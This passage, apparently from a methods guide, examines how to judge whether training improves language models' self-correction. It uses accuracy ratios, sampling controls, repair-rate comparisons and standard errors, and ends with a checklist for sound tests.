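ReflectRL's scores on its nine tests are all for first answers, so they show that reflection can help a model learn to solve problems, much as training on critiques did, but not that the trained model is better at revising. The largest gain, on a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC-Challenge, is hard to interpret. Accuracy rose from 22.5% after ordinary training to 65.4% with ReflectRL, but most of the questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the ordinary model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form.

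## Judging whether training improved reflection or first-pass skill

A model that does better on later turns after training may have learned to reflect, or it may have become better at mathematics or had more chances to succeed. Zhang and colleagues used reflective augmentation to train Mistral-7B to add a second method and a related problem to each answer. Their results are a useful example because they include the model's accuracy on each turn for many kinds of training data.

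### Comparing the third turn with the first

A quick check is to divide third-turn accuracy by first-turn accuracy. The last column of the table comes from a rough model explained below.

| Training of Mistral-7B | First turn | Third turn | Ratio | Third turn predicted from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.3% | 15.3% | 27% | (used for fitting) |
| Standard, reflection after the answer | 60.1% | 27.5% | 46% | 18.9% |
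| Resampled answers | 66.2% | 23.6% | 36% | 26.0% |
| Two sets of resampled answers | 67.9% | 28.0% | 41% | 28.3% |
| Resampled answers, reflection after the answer | 72.9% | 36.2% | 50% | 35.6% |
| Resampled answers, reflection before the answer | 72.8% | 20.6% | 28% | 35.4% |

If training had raised accuracy on every turn in the same proportion, the ratio would have stayed at 27%. Adding reflective sections to the standard data raised it to 46%, so the third turn improved proportionally much more than the first. Comparing the 28% for reflections before the answer with 50% shows the effect of order better than comparing it with 46%, because the 46% model had no resampled answers in its training data.

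A model can have a high ratio and still perform very poorly. LLaMA2-chat, one of the weakest models in the MathChat tests, got 15.1% of first questions and 8.1% of third questions right. Its ratio is 54%, higher than that of any model in the table. A model can also answer the third question correctly after getting the first one wrong, so the ratio doesn't measure how often a model that got the first question right also got the third one right.

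The ratio can also rise with no change in reflection, because the third question is harder than the first. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with the same probability, and the third question takes c times as many steps. If first-turn accuracy is x₁, third-turn accuracy is x₁ᶜ, and the ratio, x₁ᶜ⁻¹, rises with x₁. The standard model's scores fit c = 3.27, which gives the predictions in the last column.

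By this measure, the rise from 27% to 36% with resampled answers does not indicate better reflection, because the model did slightly worse on the third turn than its first-turn accuracy predicts. Adding reflective sections to the standard data put the model almost 9 points above the prediction. When the training data also contained resampled answers, the model with reflective sections scored almost exactly as predicted. Gemma-7B shows the same pattern, scoring 7 points above its prediction with standard data and 1 point below with resampled answers.

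This is a crude model with one fitted number, and fitting it to the resampled-answers row instead leaves 3 points of the 36.2% unexplained. Still, it casts some doubt on how much of the best model's third-turn score comes from reflection. In the experiment on order, the model that reflects before answering scores 15 points below the prediction, so another possible explanation for the result is that its long answers hurt it on later turns more than reflecting afterwards helped the other model.

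Rewriting each third question so that it stands alone would largely settle whether training improved reflection or first-pass skill. If training raises accuracy on the rewritten questions as much as in conversation, the model has simply become better at harder problems.

### Repeated sampling as a control for extra attempts

In the text-only version of MINT, where the model may answer up to five times and hears after each mistake that it was wrong, the standard model got 20.9% of the 273 problems right on its first turn and 28.9% within five. To find out whether the later turns added more than extra attempts would have, one needs to know how often five independent answers would include a correct one. A tempting shortcut is the formula

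1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the accuracy of one attempt and k is the number of attempts. With p = 20.9% and k = 5, it gives 69%, which would make the five turns of feedback look disastrous.

The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested it on many attempts by small Pythia models at 128 MATH problems. The formula held for each problem, but average success rose far more slowly because the models had a very small chance of solving some problems. The correct figure is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all problems, where pᵢ is the model's accuracy on problem i.

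If the standard model always solved the same 57 of the 273 problems and never solved the others, five attempts would leave it at 20.9%. Suppose instead that it always solves 15% of the problems, solves another 20% of them three times in ten, and never solves the rest. Its first-pass accuracy would be 21%, and five independent attempts would reach about 32%, more than it achieved with feedback. The published scores don't rule this out, so the tester has to run the control on the same problems.

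One way is to draw n answers to each problem and count the c correct ones. The chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one correct answer is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 5, the result is 78%. The tester then averages over the problems.

The control should also use the same randomness as the revisions. Zhang and colleagues had their models always pick the most probable next token when solving single questions, which produces the same answer every time. Sampling produces varied answers but can change accuracy. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.3% on a set of MATH problems when it always picked the most probable token and 55.7% with one sampled answer.

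For MINT, the right control counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, because MINT checks answers against an answer key and ends each conversation at the first correct one. A system without an answer key has to settle on one answer, so its control is a majority vote, which picks the most common of several independent answers.

Mirzaei also compared prompting methods with majority votes that used the same number of tokens. The study tested seven methods on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two mathematics collections. In one method, Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. The largest model scored 66.7% on the MATH problems with Self-Refine and 73.0% with the matched vote. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in 10 of them the method did reliably worse.

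The loss comes partly from poor judgement of answers. When the 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of its own eight MATH answers, it scored 52.0%, while counting votes among the same eight gave 69.3%. For the largest model the gap was only 1.3 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The Reflexion method retries only when the model judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so it never retried. A tester should therefore count how often the revision step runs.

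These were small models that had no special training in revision and received no outside feedback. Kumar and colleagues' SCoRe model, which was trained to revise, gained more from revising each answer than from voting over the same total number of answers. In either case, comparing the revised answer with a single first answer is not enough. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that revision beat ordinary prompting, most consistently on easily checked tasks, but without a sampling control, the gains could come from having a second attempt.

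### When another model does the revising

When a stronger model revises a weaker one's work, a single fresh attempt by the stronger model is an especially important control. In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026), GPT-4o-mini answered 198 graduate-level science questions and Gemini Flash revised the answers. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4%, but Gemini Flash got 89.9% right without seeing the drafts, so asking it directly would have produced the whole gain.

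They also replaced each draft with an empty one in the same format. On the science questions this made almost no difference, and Gemini Flash scored 90.4%. On programming problems, the empty draft was a valid program that did nothing. It raised accuracy by 25.9 points for one pair of models and 42.9 for the other, compared with asking the revising model directly. Real drafts by the weaker model led to lower accuracy than empty ones. A tester who compared revision only with a direct answer would credit the draft's content with an improvement that came from the form of the request.

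When the stronger model wrote the drafts instead, their content usually helped the weaker model. The value of showing an earlier answer therefore depends heavily on which model wrote it, and this is another reason to test a model on its own answers.

### How much of a difference could be chance

For a score p on n problems, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would typically vary from one random set of problems to another, is

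√(p(1 − p) / n)

On the 273 MINT problems, the standard error is 2.7 points for the standard model's score of 28.9% and 3.0 points for the 39.6% scored by the model trained with reflective sections. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.7² + 3.0²), or about 4.0 points. The difference of 10.6 points is 2.6 standard errors, which would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 19 points.

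Smaller gaps on this test are weak evidence. Resampled answers raised first-turn accuracy from 20.9% to 23.1%, a difference of six problems and well under one standard error. The result is clearer on MathChat's 1,319 problems, where reflective sections raised third-turn accuracy by almost 8 standard errors but first-turn accuracy by only about 2.

Both models answered the same problems, so a paired comparison is usually more precise than an unpaired one. It uses only the problems that exactly one model solved. The model with reflective sections solved 29 more MINT problems than the standard one. Zhang and colleagues don't publish how many problems each model alone solved, but if the counts were 49 and 20, the standard error of the difference would be about √69, or 8 problems, and the difference would be 3.5 standard errors from zero. In Mirzaei's paired comparisons on 150 questions, the standard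 errors ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points, and Mirzaei estimates that unpaired ones would be about √2 times as large.

Testing many methods also produces some false alarms. Mirzaei's ten reliable losses passed a correction for the number of methods tried with each model and collection, but only two passed a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons.

None of this accounts for chance variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained models on three separately written sets of reflective sections, and these scored 60.1%, 62.7% and 60.8% on the first pass of GSM8K. The researchers did not repeat the follow-up, error-correction or MINT tests with these models. A team that trains one model with each method and finds a difference of 2 or 3 points should repeat both training runs before trying to explain the difference.

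### Why repair rates of different models are hard to compare

A model's first-pass skill can affect its repair rate, because each model's rate comes from a different set of problems, the ones it first got wrong. A strong model's remaining errors are mostly on hard problems.

Two models that are equally good at revising can have very different repair rates if they fail on different problems. On a test with 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard problems, for example, both might repair half of their errors on medium problems and a tenth on hard ones. The weaker model fails all the medium and hard problems and repairs 16 of 40, or 40%. The stronger model fails only the hard problems and repairs 1 of 10, or 10%.

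*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports such a pattern. Three models answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each then had to check its wrong solutions and correct any errors, without being told that the solutions were wrong.

| Model | First-pass accuracy | Repaired | Repair rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 16.7% | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 26.8% | 20–34% |
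| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 29.1% | 22–37% |

The two weaker models repaired their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as DeepSeek-Chat. The paper calls this a paradox, but three more repairs would have brought DeepSeek-Chat level with GPT-3.5-turbo. A model with a true repair rate of 28% would, by chance, repair five or fewer of 30 errors about 12% of the time.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The models could verify and solve again for up to three rounds, and GPT-3.5-turbo repaired 67.9% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 60.8%, but DeepSeek-Chat only 20.0%. This gap is far too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that DeepSeek-Chat's errors were on harder problems. It doesn't show that the weaker models are better at reflection, because extra attempts would also fix more errors on easier problems.

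The paper's explanation is that weak models make shallow calculation errors, while strong ones misread the problem or reason badly. The evidence for this is poor because the models classified their own errors, and Claude 3 Haiku had recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong. The paper doesn't report how many errors each model classified, and the percentages could come from samples of only eight or nine.

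In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. Models answered 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning and were told when an answer was wrong. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate, repaired 41.3% of its errors, while Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large, the least accurate, repaired about 17%. Guessing among the other three options would repair 33.3%. DeepSeek-R1 made only about 37 errors, so it repaired roughly three more than guessing would have. The two weakest models did much worse than guessing, so they must often have kept their rejected answer or moved to another tempting wrong one.

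One study tested three models and the other tested five, on different tasks, so these results can't establish whether stronger models repair more or less. Tao and colleagues' figures do show why it helps to compare a repair rate with a baseline for the same errors. For questions that aren't multiple-choice, the baseline is how often the model solves the problems it got wrong when it starts them afresh.

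Without the verdict, asking a model to reconsider did little in their study. For four of the five models, the second answers were statistically no better than new ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were slightly worse. Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become more certain of the right answer without outside information. But people doing the same task had no outside information either, and their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. Checking one's work can help without new facts, so the models' failure needs another explanation.

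Repair rates are easier to compare before and after training if the base model is the same and first-pass accuracy barely changes. On MINT mathematics, the standard Mistral model failed 216 problems on its first turn and later solved 22 of them (10%). The model trained with reflective sections failed 212 and later solved 47 (22%). The two models probably failed many of the same problems, so a difference in how hard the errors were to fix is unlikely to explain the gap, but trying different options on the multiple-choice questions might explain it.

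### Reflection inside a single reply

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "Wait" and check the answer before they finish. This checking is part of the first pass, but people often cite it as evidence that a model can correct itself.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 replies from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and people accepted 94% of a sample of its marks. The researchers then compared each answer with the next one in the same reply. More than 90% of the reflections kept the same answer, and for most models and problem sets, under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

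The 2% is a share of all reflections, most of which began from an answer that was already right. If four-fifths began that way, a 2% share would mean the model corrected a tenth of the wrong answers it reconsidered. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. This gain is small but not negligible for a strong model. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B stop at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so it made a quarter more errors.

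Much of the checking seems unnecessary. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, stopped models from writing "Wait" when the models gave it a low probability. This made the replies 8% to 19% shorter, with about the same accuracy.

Kang and colleagues also measured how much of a training gain came from better first answers and how much from better reflection, which few studies do. They fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off at either the first possible answer or the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longer solutions, which contained more reflection, raised final accuracy by about 4 points more than training on the shorter ones. Of this difference, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Reinforcement learning similarly raised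 first-answer accuracy in two other models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1.

Choosing examples that contained corrections didn't help either. The researchers built training sets in which anywhere from none to all of the solutions changed a wrong answer to a right one. The fine-tuned Llama model's chance of correcting a wrong answer at its next attempt was 5.0% with none and 5.3% with all. For Qwen, it was 4.1% and 3.6%.

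No user asks for a revision in these experiments, so they provide little evidence about how a model responds to being told it is wrong. They do show that training on reflective text can improve mainly a model's first answers. Higher accuracy after such training therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to correct itself.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested prompted revision on an open-ended task. Eight models had to invent or find trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, without copying those in published psychological tests. In a well-known example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. When a question broke the rules, the model got another try, with either advice it had written about the failure or just a request to replace the question.

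The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Among failed retries, 85% broke the same rule as before, compared with the 75% expected by chance given how common each fault was. The plain request worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. Only a written explanation of the failure did better overall, by about one question. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from another attempt.

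This result is more relevant to prompted revision than Kang and colleagues' results are, but less relevant to mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Three language models judged the questions, and they agreed only moderately with human judges (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two people judging separately agreed with each other no better, so some of the repeated faults may be disputable.

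### A checklist for a sound test

1. Test the model before and after training with the same problems, prompts, sampling settings and length limits.
2. Publish first-turn accuracy beside every later score, and count repairs and losses separately.
3. Question right and wrong answers in the same words, and check that repairs outnumber losses at the model's starting accuracy.
4. Use the model's own errors, even if the test also includes planted ones.
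5. Run fresh attempts on the same problems, with the same stopping rule and about the same number of tokens.
6. Give the same wrong answers empty feedback, to find out what the comments add.
7. Prefer problems without answer options. Otherwise, report what guessing would score.
8. Compare repair rates only on problems that both models got wrong, or compare each model with its own fresh attempts.
9. Give a paired interval for each difference, state how many comparisons were made in all, and repeat the training if the difference is small.
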